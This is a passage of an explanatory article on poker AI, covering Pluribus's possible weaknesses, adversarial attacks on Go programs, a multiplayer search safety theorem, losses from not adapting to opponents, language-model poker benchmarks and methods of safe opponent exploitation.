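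Spotting a weakness takes more hands than this in many situations. An observer needs several hundred decisions of the same kind to tell a player who calls 40% of the time from one who calls 50%. A few hundred pots can't include that many similar decisions, because the cards, bet sizes and number of players vary. The professionals could have noticed a general habit, such as never bluffing on the river, but not most small errors in particular situations.

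Ferguson, Elias and Loeliger had a better opportunity, because each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus and could watch them all make the same kinds of decisions. But Elias's standard error was 22 mbb/game over 5,000 hands, which implies about 49 over any 1,000 of them, so he could have found a way to gain 50 mbb/game in his last 1,000 hands without leaving clear evidence of it. Brown and Sandholm report no test of whether the humans did better as they gained experience.

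The professionals' results are good evidence that Pluribus had no large weakness an expert would soon notice without software, but they are weak evidence of how it would do against an opponent who could query the program millions of times and train against it.

### Other programs that beat experts

Brown and Sandholm said in July 2019 that humans had eventually learned to beat the StarCraft 2 and Dota 2 programs, but their remark doesn't cover later versions. The weaknesses of Go programs, which a trained adversary exposed, are better documented.

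KataGo is an open-source Go program far stronger than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes adversaries trained to beat it. The most successful one leads KataGo to form a ring of stones that it wrongly evaluates as safe, then captures the ring. Using this "cyclic" attack, the adversary won 97% of its games against a 2022 version of KataGo. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) notes that amateurs easily beat such adversaries, which win by provoking blunders and are poor at ordinary Go.

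KataGo becomes superhuman at about 64 "visits", or search steps, per move, but the attack could beat it even at 10 million. One of the attack's developers later learned to carry it out without a computer and beat several superhuman programs.

KataGo's developer responded by adding examples of the attack to its training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues found that this stopped the original adversary but not newly trained ones. One won 56% of its games against the latest version they tested, from May 2024, even when KataGo used 65,536 visits.

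The researchers then tried nine rounds in which an adversary looked for attacks and KataGo trained against them. The final version of KataGo beat every earlier adversary, but a new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the computing used for KataGo's defence, won 81% of its games against it at 512 visits. Changing the type of neural network didn't help either. The researchers suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that plays only copies of itself may never learn to handle positions that neither side would normally create.

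Pluribus also learned only by self-play, but it may be harder to attack. In training, it explored many choices a good player would avoid, and because it mixes its actions, it is hard to steer into a particular mistake.

A weakness is harder to notice in poker than in Go. A Go player can see the loss of a huge group of stones, but luck can hide a loss of 50 mbb/game for thousands of poker hands. A program that never adapts would also keep losing to a successful attack until its developers changed it.

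Attackers trained the Go adversaries by running KataGo's network on positions they chose. Anyone can do this because KataGo's code is public, but outsiders have no such access to Pluribus. The lack of a known attack on Pluribus is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

### A safety theorem for several players

Pluribus's unsafe search during a hand is another possible weakness, because it may produce a worse strategy than the blueprint. In *Safe Subgame Resolving in Multiplayer Games* (November 2026), Li and Huang proved the first conditional safety theorem for search with three or more players who act independently.

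Let $\sigma^0$ be the blueprint strategies of all the players. Player $i$ searches a subgame $S$ and changes only their own strategy there, which gives $\sigma^1$. Let $\text{Gap}(\sigma)$ be the best-response gap. The theorem states that

$$\text{Gap}(\sigma^1) \le \text{Gap}(\sigma^0) + A_i^S(\sigma^0) + \Theta + \sum_q M_q + \varepsilon_i$$

The four added terms limit how much the search can increase the gap.

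- $A_i^S(\sigma^0)$, the activation term, is the most that player $i$ could have gained by changing their play in the subgame while everyone else followed the blueprint.
- $\varepsilon_i$, the solve error, is the part of that possible gain that the search failed to achieve.
- $M_q$, the margin deficit, is how much more opponent $q$ could win in the subgame by playing a best response to the new strategy than $q$ would have won under the blueprint. It counts only the hands where $q$ could do better, weighted by how likely chance and the other players are to produce the situation. The bound adds these amounts for all opponents.
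- $\Theta$, the structural tax, limits the change in the players' combined winnings. It is zero in poker without a casino fee.

Checking each opponent separately isn't enough. Suppose a search changes Bob's play so that he wins a chip from Ann and loses one to Carol. Ann could avoid the loss by changing her reply, so the most she can gain by deviating rises from zero to one. But her best possible result hasn't changed, so her margin deficit is zero. Only Carol's margin deficit, which is one, reflects the change.

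The activation term covers a different case. Suppose Ann can stop the game and take a chip from Bob, or continue. If she continues, Bob can break even or win a chip from her. In the blueprint, she continues and he breaks even, so each could gain one chip by changing strategy. If search leads Bob to take the chip instead, Ann could gain two by stopping. This gap has doubled even though Bob's play has improved, so a larger gap doesn't always mean the player who searched has become easier to beat.

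After each search, the program can use the theorem to check the new strategy. It computes every opponent's best response within the subgame and calculates an upper limit on how much the gap could grow. If that limit exceeds a chosen tolerance, the program discards the new strategy and keeps the blueprint.

### Tests on small poker games

Li and Huang tested the check, which they call a certificate, on three-player Kuhn and Leduc poker. They used blueprints of varying quality, including some with random errors, and counted an update as harmful if it raised the gap by more than 0.02 antes.

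They compared three kinds of search. The first plays a best response to opponents who follow the blueprint. The second, the "standard gadget", is a form of safe search from two-player games. The third, the "belief-corrected gadget", also weights the possible hands by every player's earlier actions, as Pluribus does.

| Game | Search method | Harmful updates | Updates the certificate accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
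| Kuhn | Best response | 80% | 5% |
| Kuhn | Standard gadget | 29% | 41% |
| Kuhn | Belief-corrected gadget | 20% | 43% |
| Leduc | Best response | 12% | 80% |
| Leduc | Standard gadget | 2% | 86% |
| Leduc | Belief-corrected gadget | 2% | 87% |

The certificate flagged every harmful update. It also rejected some harmless ones, which made up 30% of all standard-gadget updates in Kuhn poker and 12% in Leduc.

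Li and Huang repeated the Kuhn test with up to six players. Across all the tests, 12% to 100% of the updates made by the best-response search, the most aggressive of the three methods, were harmful without a certificate. With six players, the two gadget methods each did harm in four of eleven updates (36%). The certificate again detected every harmful update. The certificate took about 27 seconds per update, compared with 170 minutes for a gadget search.

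### What the theorem means for Pluribus

The tests show that search can increase the best-response gap even in games far simpler than hold'em, but not how often Pluribus's searches do so. The belief-corrected gadget is the closest match to Pluribus's search, but it gives opponents an alternative to entering the subgame, which Pluribus's search does not. The gadget's harm rate also fell from 20% on Kuhn to 2% on Leduc, so the rate for hold'em could be very different from either.

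Li and Huang write that programs such as Pluribus could use the certificate directly, but their theorem covers only searches that continue to the end of the game. This excludes Pluribus's searches in the first round, and those in the second round that begin with three or more players. An opponent's best response might not be among the four continuation strategies that Pluribus considers, so the certificate might not account for all of the harm. Li and Huang call this the main open problem.

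Pluribus's other searches reach the end of the hand, but they use a simplified model that allows only a few bet sizes. Searches that start before the last round also group cards together in later rounds. Finding a best response within that model would take little compute, but it would not reveal any weakness that depends on the omitted bets or card differences. A full check would need a best response in the real subgame, which is much larger.

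Returning to the blueprint after a failed check might not help Pluribus much either. In Brown and Sandholm's two-player tests, even unsafe search was much less exploitable than a blueprint with as few card groups as Pluribus's. The certificate limits only how much the best-response gap can grow beyond the blueprint's, and nobody has measured the blueprint's gap for six-player hold'em.

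## Estimating what is lost by not adapting

Pluribus makes no attempt to win extra chips from an opponent with bad habits. The cost of this against a particular opponent is the amount a best response would win from them, minus the amount the fixed strategy wins. If the opponent plays strategy $y$ and the fixed strategy is $x^*$, the loss is

$$L(y) = \max_x u(x,y) - u(x^*,y)$$

In the river example, against a caller who never folds, a best response wins 100 chips and the equilibrium strategy wins 75, so a player who doesn't adapt wins 25 fewer.

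The loss from not adapting is usually less than the opponent's exploitability, because many mistakes lose chips even against a player who doesn't notice them. If an opponent would lose 10 chips a hand to a best response and already loses 4 to the equilibrium strategy, not adapting loses 6 chips a hand. Even a good adaptive player would recover only part of that, because they have to learn the opponent's habits first.

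### Exact losses in small games

In Kuhn poker and Leduc hold'em, a computer can calculate both terms exactly by finding the best response and averaging the fixed strategy's winnings over every deal and betting sequence.

*AlphaExploitem* reports how much a best response and an equilibrium strategy each win against a set of simple, deliberately flawed opponents. One, a "nit", bets and calls only with the king in Kuhn poker. If the nit passes first, it can't hold the king and will fold to any bet, so a player with the jack should always bluff. An equilibrium player bluffs in that spot only one time in three. Averaged over the two seats, a best response wins a quarter of a chip per hand from the nit, and the equilibrium strategy wins nothing.

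The table shows some of the results for Leduc hold'em, in chips per hand, when each player antes one chip. The equilibrium scores come from 20,000 simulated hands per opponent, so they are slightly uncertain.

| Opponent | Best response wins | Equilibrium wins | Loss from not adapting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maniac (raises 95% of the time) | 2.37 | 0.37 | 2.00 |
| Random | 2.38 | 0.66 | 1.72 |
| Loose and aggressive | 1.83 | 0.54 | 1.29 |
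| Calling station (always calls) | 1.47 | 0.64 | 0.83 |
| Nit | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.57 |
| Folder (folds 95% of the time) | 1.09 | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| Rock (very cautious) | 0.52 | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| Average of all eight opponents | 1.53 | 0.41 | 1.12 |

On average, the equilibrium strategy won about 27% of what a best response would have won. The folder is nearly twice as exploitable as the nit, but a player who doesn't adapt gives up slightly less against the folder, because the equilibrium strategy wins more than half of what a best response would. These opponents are caricatures, so the figures don't show how much a fixed strategy gives up against typical players.

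The loss also depends on which equilibrium strategy the player uses. In Kuhn poker, a best response wins one chip per hand from an opponent who never bets and always folds to a bet. The published equilibrium score against this opponent is 0.144, which is 0.856 less. *AlphaExploitem* says its equilibrium player bluffs with a third of its jacks when acting first, but the scores match a player that bluffs with a tenth of them. Bluffing with a third would have won 0.222 chips per hand, reducing the loss to 0.778.

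### Learning from earlier hands

A program also called AlphaExploitem tries to recover this loss. One part of its neural network summarizes each completed hand against the current opponent, including every action and any cards shown. Another part combines those summaries, and separate parts process the cards and betting in the current hand.

AlphaExploitem learned by trial and error against strong earlier versions of itself, a set of hand-written weak players, and a wider selection of its past versions that could also adapt. The researchers compared it with two programs that could not see past hands, one trained only by self-play and the other against the same kinds of opponents as AlphaExploitem. They also tested the finished program with its record of past hands hidden.

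The table gives average winnings in chips per hand. The original results are in big blinds, but these games have no blinds, and the unit equals the one-chip ante.

| Player | Kuhn, opponents from training | Leduc, opponents from training | Leduc, new opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best response | 0.41 | 1.53 | 1.92 |
| AlphaExploitem | 0.38 | 1.10 | 1.16 |
| AlphaExploitem without past hands | 0.09 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
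| Equilibrium | 0.08 | 0.41 | 0.53 |

The self-play baseline won about 0.03 chips a hand in Kuhn poker and 0.5 in Leduc against the opponents from training. AlphaExploitem won roughly twice as much in Leduc, and recovered about 60% of what the equilibrium strategy gave up against those opponents and about 45% against new ones. It did less well against new opponents in Kuhn poker, winning 0.10 chips a hand compared with 0.04 for the equilibrium strategy.

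Some of the program's gain in Leduc came from its training rather than from adapting during play. When it could not see past hands, it still won 0.54 from the opponents it had trained against, compared with 0.41 for the equilibrium strategy, because training had fitted its general style to that group. Against new opponents, it won about as much as the equilibrium strategy. A fixed strategy can therefore profit from habits that are common among a group of opponents, but it may lose this advantage when the group changes.

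AlphaExploitem lost slightly against an equilibrium player in Leduc. This result is weak evidence about its safety, because an equilibrium player doesn't try to exploit anyone. The researchers did not measure how exploitable AlphaExploitem is, and none of the weak test opponents tried to exploit it.

### Smaller gains against subtler mistakes

Caen and colleagues trained StratFormer, another program that adapts to opponents in Leduc hold'em. It first played the equilibrium strategy while learning to predict what its opponents would do. It then learned to move towards a best response, departing further from equilibrium against more exploitable opponents. During play, it tracks how often the opponent folds, calls and raises in five kinds of situation, such as when facing a raise.

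The twelve test opponents make only mistakes that the equilibrium strategy doesn't profit from, so the loss from not adapting equals their full exploitability. The loss ranges from 0.15 to 1.26 big blinds a hand and averages 0.46. StratFormer won an average of 0.106 big blinds a hand more than the equilibrium strategy, recovering a little less than a quarter of the loss.

Most of that gain came from one opponent, the extreme maniac. StratFormer's average gain against the other eleven was only 0.04. It did better than the equilibrium strategy against eight of the twelve. But with only three trials per opponent, the margins of error should be about twice as wide as published, which leaves five clear gains and one clear loss.

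StratFormer's one clear loss was against an opponent who called slightly too often. Caen and colleagues suspect that it bluffed too much against this opponent, who rarely folded. A program can predict an opponent's actions fairly well and still choose the wrong response.

StratFormer also did 0.05 worse than the equilibrium strategy against an equilibrium opponent. If the rest of the field resembled the twelve test opponents, its average gain would disappear once about two thirds of the field played the equilibrium strategy:

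$$\tfrac{2}{3}(-0.05) + \tfrac{1}{3}(0.106) \approx 0$$

Here too, the published exploitability figures describe the opponents. The researchers did not measure how exploitable StratFormer itself became.

### Bounds for full hold'em

Full no-limit hold'em is too large for researchers to compute an exact best response, and nobody has a complete record of how a human would play every hand in every situation. Researchers can instead have an adaptive program and a fixed one play the same opponents. The adaptive program can't win more on average than a best response would, so, apart from luck, the fixed program gives up at least the difference between the two programs' win rates by not adapting.

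For a few simple opponents, the most a player could win can be calculated exactly. In the heads-up game, someone who folds to every bet loses at most their blinds, which average 75 bb/100, and a player who raises every hand wins all of it. In *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, GTO Wizard AI, the company's near-equilibrium program, won 64.6 ± 3.3 bb/100 against such an opponent. That is about 10 bb/100 less than it could have won by adapting, probably because it folded some weak hands before the opponent had a chance to fold.

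The loss can be far larger against an opponent that appears competent. GTO Wizard AI beat Slumbot by 19.4 bb/100 without adapting to it. But in 2016, Lisý and Bowling used the local best response method to win 402 bb/100 from that year's version of Slumbot. If the later version had similar weaknesses, GTO Wizard AI won less than a twentieth of what it could have won.

That comparison exaggerates what a player could gain at the table, because an ordinary opponent can't look up Slumbot's strategy.

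GTO Wizard AI's win rate is still high compared with those of other programs. *SpinGPT* (Maugin and Cazenave, 2025) lists wins over Slumbot of 3.6 bb/100 for Baby Tartanian8, 4.5 for ReBeL and 11.2 for AlphaHoldem, the program that AlphaExploitem extends. Maugin and Cazenave's own program, a language model trained to imitate a professional's decisions, won 13.4 bb/100 after they replaced its all-in bets with smaller ones. The margin of error was 12.9, so its true win rate could be close to zero or higher than GTO Wizard AI's.

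### Patrick's results against human players

Patrick, the exploitative program described in *Playing the Player*, played humans for real money. It sorts opponents into types according to how many hands they play and how aggressive they are, then looks for individual weaknesses. For example, if someone folds to 80% of bets in the third round, Patrick may bluff whatever cards it holds. A pot-sized bluff of 100 chips would then win an average of

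$$0.8 \times 100 - 0.2 \times 100 = 60$$

chips, even if the bluffing hand always loses when called.

Patrick played 64,267 hands of six-player hold'em on the site 888poker between 1 January and 26 February 2023, with blinds of one and two cents. The table shows how the site's fee affected its results.

| Measure | bb/100 | Dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Winnings before the fee | +13.8 | +178 |
| Fee | −10.8 | −139 |
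| Winnings after the fee | +3.0 | +38 |
| After a partial refund of the fee | +3.7 | +48 |

The average player in the field lost 13.0 bb/100 after fees. Most of this loss came from the fees rather than poor play. Patrick's gain of 13.8 bb/100 before fees came from as many as five opponents at a time, so at a full table each lost an average of about 2.8 bb/100. If they paid fees at about the same rate as Patrick, their total loss would be close to 13.0 bb/100.

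The result after fees is also less certain than the white paper suggests. The paper gives a margin of error of about 2 bb/100, but the spread of Pluribus's uncorrected results implies a standard error of at least 3 bb/100 over this many hands. Patrick's win before fees is about four times that, so it is unlikely to be luck. But the profit after fees, 3.0 bb/100, is no larger than the standard error, so Patrick may not have had a lasting edge large enough to cover the fee.

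*Playing the Player* treats Patrick's profit as validation of its exploitative approach, but no equilibrium program played against the same opponents. Patrick did better than the average player, and a good equilibrium program might have too, since casual players make many mistakes that lose chips against any sound strategy. To measure the gain from exploitation, the developers would have needed to run a near-equilibrium program in the same games, or Patrick with its exploitative parts switched off. Spiderdime Systems, which built Patrick, published the white paper, though it also released the hand histories for others to check.

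Patrick also had few hands in which to learn about most of its opponents. It played against 7,159 people, in a format that moves players to a new table whenever they fold. Even if every table was full, it played an average of only about 45 hands with each opponent during the trial. Most of any gain from exploitation therefore probably came from habits common to a type of player rather than from studying individuals.

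In *CEO-Poker*, an undergraduate thesis, Li (2026) made the comparison that Patrick's trial lacked by having an adaptive program and Slumbot play the same clearly flawed opponents in two-player no-limit hold'em. The adaptive program won substantially more from them than Slumbot did, although it did not beat Slumbot in direct play. This is better evidence for exploitation, but Slumbot is so exploitable that it is a poor stand-in for an equilibrium strategy. A closer approximation might have won more or less from the same opponents.

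### What a fixed strategy wins from language models

Language models are useful test opponents because they have learned a lot of poker theory but still make serious mistakes. In March 2026, *GTO Wizard Benchmark* reported 5,000-hand matches between GTO Wizard AI and each of several models. The models played without a solver or calculator, and AIVAT corrected the results for luck.

GPT-5.3 did best, losing 16 bb/100. GPT-4, released in 2023, lost 136, about twice as much as a program that folded every hand. Even the best models sometimes misread their cards. GPT-5.3 got the suits wrong in about 2% of hands, for example by treating the queen of diamonds and nine of spades as the same suit.

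*PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, May 2026) reports results for newer models and also tests them with written guidance from experienced players. In the guided tests, a conventional program identified the situation, selected the relevant advice and narrowed the choice of actions, and the language model made the final decision.

| Model | Without guidance, bb/100 | With guidance, bb/100 |
|---|---|---|
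| GPT-5.5 | −13.2 ± 2.5 | −5.7 ± 2.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −17.0 ± 2.8 | −8.7 ± 6.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −20.4 ± 4.4 | −8.0 ± 2.9 |

The margins appear to be standard errors, in which case the improvement for Claude Opus 4.7 could be luck. With guidance, all three models lost less than the 19.4 bb/100 that Slumbot had lost to the same program, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 lost less than that even without guidance. This doesn't mean they would beat Slumbot in a direct match. Models have improved quickly, so newer ones may lose less.

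GTO Wizard AI won all these matches without adapting. Its margins over the unaided models were about three to four times the 5 bb/100 that a strong professional earns, so a fixed strategy can win a lot when opponents make mistakes that lose money against it.

*GTO Wizard Benchmark* distinguishes expected value (EV) mistakes from frequency mistakes. An EV mistake is an action that loses chips against an equilibrium strategy, such as folding a very strong hand. A frequency mistake is taking a reasonable action too often or too rarely, and an equilibrium player doesn't profit from it.

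The benchmark's results therefore understate how exploitable the models are. When GPT-5.3 faced a raise before the community cards were dealt, it re-raised with only its best hands and called with nearly everything else. An observant opponent could fold to those re-raises much more often, but GTO Wizard AI keeps playing as if they included bluffs.

If language models learn to avoid EV mistakes but remain predictable, GTO Wizard AI will win less from them, but a good exploiter could still win a lot. Its developers plan to add opponent modelling so the benchmark can measure both kinds of mistake. Google also launched a poker benchmark in 2026. According to its *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, models must infer their opponents' hands and adapt to their playing styles.

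### How opponents and fees change the loss

A player deciding whether to adapt has to consider the whole field. Suppose adapting wins an extra 20 bb/100 from weak players but loses 3 against strong ones because of wrong guesses. If half the opponents are weak, adapting gains an average of 8.5 bb/100. If only one in ten is weak, it loses 0.7:

$$0.1 \times 20 + 0.9 \times (-3) = -0.7$$

The gain from adapting also depends on the kind of mistakes opponents make. A fixed strategy already wins a good deal from people who make obvious errors, so adapting may add less against them than against someone who plays sensible actions at the wrong frequencies. Methods that limit the loss from misjudging an opponent can make adapting worthwhile against stronger players.

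A fee can make a modest difference in skill determine whether a player makes or loses money. Suppose a fixed program would win 9 bb/100 before fees in Patrick's games, and adapting would raise this to 13.8. After a fee of 10.8 bb/100, the fixed program would lose 1.8 and the adaptive one would win 3.0. Not adapting lowers the result by 4.8 bb/100 with or without the fee, but with the fee, the game is worth playing only for the adaptive program.

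Adapting can also change how much a player pays in fees. The site takes its share from the pots, so someone who plays more hands to profit from weak opponents will usually pay more. A near-equilibrium program can take the fee into account too. GTO Wizard AI, for example, can play in games with a fee. Pluribus trained without one, so in a casino it would lose something by not adjusting to the rules, as well as by not adjusting to its opponents.

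## Exploiting opponents within a set limit on losses

A player who adapts to an opponent can win some of the chips a fixed strategy would miss, but loses chips if the opponent model is wrong or the opponent changes strategy. Safe exploitation adapts while keeping the expected loss within a set limit, however the opponent plays.

In the river example, suppose the bettor thinks the caller never folds and is willing to risk 10 chips a hand. The bettor can then bluff with 30% of the worthless hands instead of half. This wins 85 chips on average if the caller always calls. If the caller has started folding to every bet, it wins 65, 10 fewer than the equilibrium strategy would win.

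In larger games, a program can work towards the same compromise in steps.

1. Start with an equilibrium strategy, or the closest available approximation.
2. Record the opponent's actions, and their cards when they show them.
3. Build an opponent model from these records.
4. Compute a response that profits if the model is right.
5. Calculate the most that any opponent could win from that response.
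6. Use the response if this amount is within the limit. Otherwise, try a more cautious response or return to the equilibrium strategy.

The program repeats steps 2 to 6 as it sees more hands.

### How many hands a model needs

Suppose a player wants to know whether an opponent's pot-sized river bets are bluffs one time in three, as in equilibrium, or half the time. On average, calling a 100-chip bet breaks even at the equilibrium rate but wins 50 chips if half the bets are bluffs.

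If a fraction $q$ of the bets are bluffs and the player sees the cards behind $n$ of them, the standard error of the observed fraction is

$$\sqrt{\frac{q(1-q)}{n}}$$

The two rates differ by one sixth, which equals two standard errors when $n$ is about 35. Even then, if the opponent bluffs half the time, the player has only about an even chance of observing a rate that far above one third.

Collecting 35 observations may take a long time. Assuming this situation reaches a showdown once in 200 hands, the player needs about 7,000 hands. Most of the professionals in the main Pluribus experiment played fewer than that, and the 7,000 hands would answer only one question about one opponent.

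A player can learn an opponent's habits faster by starting with a reasonable guess. *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games* (2016) gives an exact method for this, using a prior that treats the initial guess as a set of imaginary observations. For example, a player might start with 30 imaginary bets, 10 of them bluffs. If eight of the next ten bets are bluffs, the estimated bluffing rate rises to 18 out of 40, or 45%, rather than to the 80% seen in those ten bets. The initial guess can come from the average habits of a population of players, but it will be misleading if this opponent is unusual.

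### Hands that never reach a showdown

Shown hands are also a biased sample, because a player who folds doesn't reveal their cards. Guo (2026), in *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring*, gives the size of the bias. For an opponent with particular cards, the frequency of action $a$ among the shown hands approaches

$$P(a \mid \text{shown}) = P(a)\,\frac{P(\text{shown} \mid a)}{P(\text{shown})}$$

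An action's frequency among shown hands equals its true frequency only if every action the opponent takes is equally likely to lead to a showdown. Suppose an opponent with a certain pair folds 50% of the time, calls 30% and raises 20%. Half of the calls lead to a showdown, but only a fifth of the raises do. Among the shown hands, the opponent appears never to fold, to call 79% of the time and to raise 21%. Observing more hands makes this estimate more precise but doesn't remove the bias.

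A player can correct the bias by using the known probabilities of the deal. Suppose an opponent who hasn't yet acted faces a bet 1,000 times and should have a strong hand about 500 of those times. If the player always continues to a showdown after a call, and the opponent shows 400 strong hands, then the opponent must have folded about 100 other strong hands.

This doesn't work if later betting ends many of the hands before a showdown. Out of 1,000 hands, one opponent might call with 400 strong hands and 100 weak ones, and another with 200 strong and 300 weak. Both call half the time, so someone who sees only the betting can't tell them apart. But a middling hand that beats only the weak ones would be ahead after 20% of the first opponent's calls and 60% of the second's. Guo calls such a pair "public twins".

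To tell them apart, the player has to check or call through to a showdown, sometimes with hands they would normally fold. Guo's method permits only probes that keep the player's worst-case average above a chosen floor. A smaller loss allowance makes learning slower. If the player's usual strategy never reaches the situation being probed, halving a small allowance doubles the number of hands needed.

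Guo tested the method on two-player endgames that begin in the third betting round, with an ante of one chip and an allowed loss of half a chip per hand. Against an opponent who folded too often on the river, a program that used only the public betting could guarantee a gain of 0.485 chips per hand from the evidence of a million hands. A program that also probed could guarantee 0.692. Their actual gains were 0.688 and 0.810, respectively, and the largest gain possible within the limit was 0.828. Against a public twin of the equilibrium strategy, the betting records never justified departing from equilibrium, no matter how many hands were played. Probing detected the difference in all 30 trials and raised no false alarms in 30 trials against an equilibrium opponent.

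These gains depend on the assumption that the opponent never changes strategy. At the Pluribus experiment's pace of 180 hands an hour, a million hands would take more than 5,500 hours.

### Restricted Nash response

Once a player has a model of an opponent, the simplest compromise is to flip a weighted coin before each hand and play a best response to the model on heads and the equilibrium strategy on tails. This is inefficient because best responses are extreme. If the model predicts that the river caller calls 51% of the time, the best response is never to bluff, which gains half a chip and risks 25.

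McCracken and Bowling (2004), in *Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games*, proposed setting a limit on losses and choosing the most profitable strategy within it. Their way of finding that strategy was practical only for very small games. Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, found one that works on simplified versions of hold'em. They change the game so that the opponent has to follow the model $m$ with probability $p$, and otherwise can play freely. The player's equilibrium strategy in this new game, the restricted Nash response, is the $x$ that achieves

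$$\max_x \left[\,p\,u(x,m) + (1-p)\min_y u(x,y)\right]$$

When $p = 0$, the solution is an ordinary equilibrium strategy, and when $p = 1$, it is a best response to the model. Self-play algorithms such as CFR can solve the changed game in much the same way as the original.

No other strategy with the same worst case can win more against the model. If one could, it would have a larger first term and an equal second term, so the solver would have returned it instead. A player can therefore vary $p$ to find the best strategies for a range of loss limits.

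The value of $p$ determines which departures from equilibrium are worth making. When several adjustments don't affect one another, the response includes one only if

$$p \times \text{gain} > (1-p) \times \text{possible loss}$$

An adjustment has to gain more than it risks at $p = 0.5$, and more than three times what it risks at $p = 0.25$. On the river, bluffing less against someone who always calls gains exactly as much as it risks, so the bettor stops bluffing only when $p$ is above one half. If the modeled opponent calls 60% of the time, $p$ has to be above five sixths. A game with many decisions usually offers some adjustments that gain a lot for little risk, and a restricted response makes those first.

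Johanson and colleagues tested the method on programs for two-player limit hold'em. They usually built each model from 5 million hands and chose $p$ so that the response could lose about 100 mbb/game in the simplified game. The table shows how much each kind of response won from the program it was designed to exploit, and its average result against eight programs, including that one.

| Target program | Best response: from target, mbb/game | Best response: average | Restricted response: from target, mbb/game | Restricted response: average | Equilibrium: from target, mbb/game |
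|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A60 | 2,170 | −142 | 582 | 78 | 93 |
| A80 | 1,048 | −148 | 293 | 46 | 41 |
| PsOpti4 | 137 | −129 | 85 | 43 | 36 |
| S1399 | 118 | −11 | 112 | 58 | 68 |

The best response to A60 lost to all seven of the other programs. The restricted response won more than six times as much from A60 as the near-equilibrium program did, and still had a positive average. But the near-equilibrium program averaged 56 mbb/game against the same group, a better average than three of the seven restricted responses the researchers tested. Restricted responses help mainly when the player has correctly identified the opponent.

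In a further test, a program prepared four restricted responses in advance and learned during a match which won the most. In matches of only 1,000 hands against two opponents that the researchers had not modelled, it won more than the near-equilibrium program did. Choosing among prepared responses takes far less evidence than building a model from scratch, but it helps only if one of the responses suits the opponent.

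### Trusting the model only where there is data

A restricted Nash response applies the same confidence $p$ to the whole model, even though a player may have seen an opponent's first decision thousands of times and never seen a particular river decision. Johanson and Bowling (2009) showed in *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies* that with fewer than 100,000 observed hands, raising $p$ made the responses both easier to exploit and less profitable against the real opponent. Where they had no data, they assumed that the opponent would call.

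Their solution, the data-biased response, sets the confidence separately for each situation $I$. In the changed game, the opponent's strategy there is

$$c(I)\,m(I) + \left(1-c(I)\right)y(I), \qquad c(I) = c_{\max}\,\frac{n_I}{s+n_I}$$

Here $m(I)$ is the model's prediction, $y(I)$ is whatever the opponent chooses freely, and $n_I$ is how many times the player has seen the opponent act in that situation. The constant $s$ determines how quickly confidence grows. With $s = 1$ and $c_{\max} = 0.9$, confidence is zero with no observations, 45% after one and 82% after ten. Where there is no data, the program plays as it would against a perfect opponent.

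In Johanson and Bowling's tests, a version in which confidence grew steadily over the first ten observations did no harm even with only 100 observed hands, though it gained very little from them. It also worked with data from the opponent playing against itself, which had been useless for restricted Nash responses. Those had needed data from hands against a special player that never folded and so forced the opponent into many different situations.

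In both sets of experiments, each observation included both players' hands, so hidden cards were not a problem. At a real table, the counts $n_I$ would come only from hands that were shown, which are a biased sample. A large count would then make the program confident in a wrong estimate.

### Risking only what opponents have given away

The methods above accept some expected loss in the worst case. In *Safe Opponent Exploitation*, Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015) showed that a player can sometimes exploit an opponent without accepting any such loss, which they had once conjectured was impossible. The player first waits for the opponent to make "gifts", their term for mistakes that lose chips against an equilibrium strategy, and then risks no more than the gifts' total value.

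Jeary and Turrini (2023), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, describe the bookkeeping. The player keeps an account $k$, which starts at zero, and after each hand updates it by

$$k_{t+1} = k_t + u(x_t, \tau_t) - v$$

where $x_t$ is the strategy the player used and $v$ is the value of the game. The strategy $\tau_t$ is the most damaging one the opponent could have been using, given the cards and actions the player saw. In one version of the rule, the player switches to a best response to the model whenever its exploitability is no more than $k$, and otherwise plays an equilibrium strategy.

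In the river example, the caller's equilibrium share of the pot is 25 chips. Suppose the bettor checks and then shows the best hand. Checking won the bettor 100 chips, but betting would have won 150 on average against a caller who calls half the time. Because the bettor has the best hand half the time, the account gains half of the 50-chip difference, or 25 chips.

The caller may now suspect that this opponent's bets are mostly bluffs and want to call every time. Doing so could lose at most 25 chips a hand, which would happen if the bettor never bluffs. The account has exactly enough to cover one such loss. If the bettor then bets and shows the best hand, the account falls back to zero and the caller returns to equilibrium. If the bettor shows a bluff, the account rises to 50 and the caller can continue.

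The account depends on the opponent's decisions, not on who won the chips. A large pot won through a lucky card is not a gift, and risking those winnings would endanger the guarantee.

Opponents can't give gifts in rock-paper-scissors, because no throw loses points on average to the equal mix. Even if an opponent throws rock a thousand times, the account stays at zero and the rule never allows the player to switch to paper. For the same reason, the river bettor can't adapt to a caller who never folds. Gifts are more common in full poker, where people fold strong hands and call with hopeless ones. The player can risk the chips gained from those mistakes to exploit other habits that equilibrium play doesn't profit from.

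Looser rules do allow exploitation in rock-paper-scissors. McCracken and Bowling give the player a small, shrinking extra allowance for possible losses each round. If the allowance in round $t$ is $1/t$ points, it adds up to about 7.5 points over 1,000 rounds. The average possible loss per round approaches zero, but the total keeps growing, so the guarantee is exact only for an endless match. *Balancing Safety and Exploitability in Opponent Modeling* instead uses a set of possible strategies that very likely includes the opponent's real one to keep the expected result above the value of the game with high probability.

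The gift rule as first stated needs an exact equilibrium strategy, which nobody has for no-limit hold'em. Jeary and Turrini therefore replace the value of the game with the worst-case result of the player's starting strategy. This lets the method work with approximate strategies, but a player whose starting strategy could lose 100 mbb/game to a perfect opponent could still lose that much after adapting. *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (2024) similarly requires only that adapting not make the strategy more exploitable.

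### Checking each strategy before using it

*Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (Li and Huang, July 2026) combines several of these ideas in a method called CS-RNR. In Leduc hold'em, the method works as follows.

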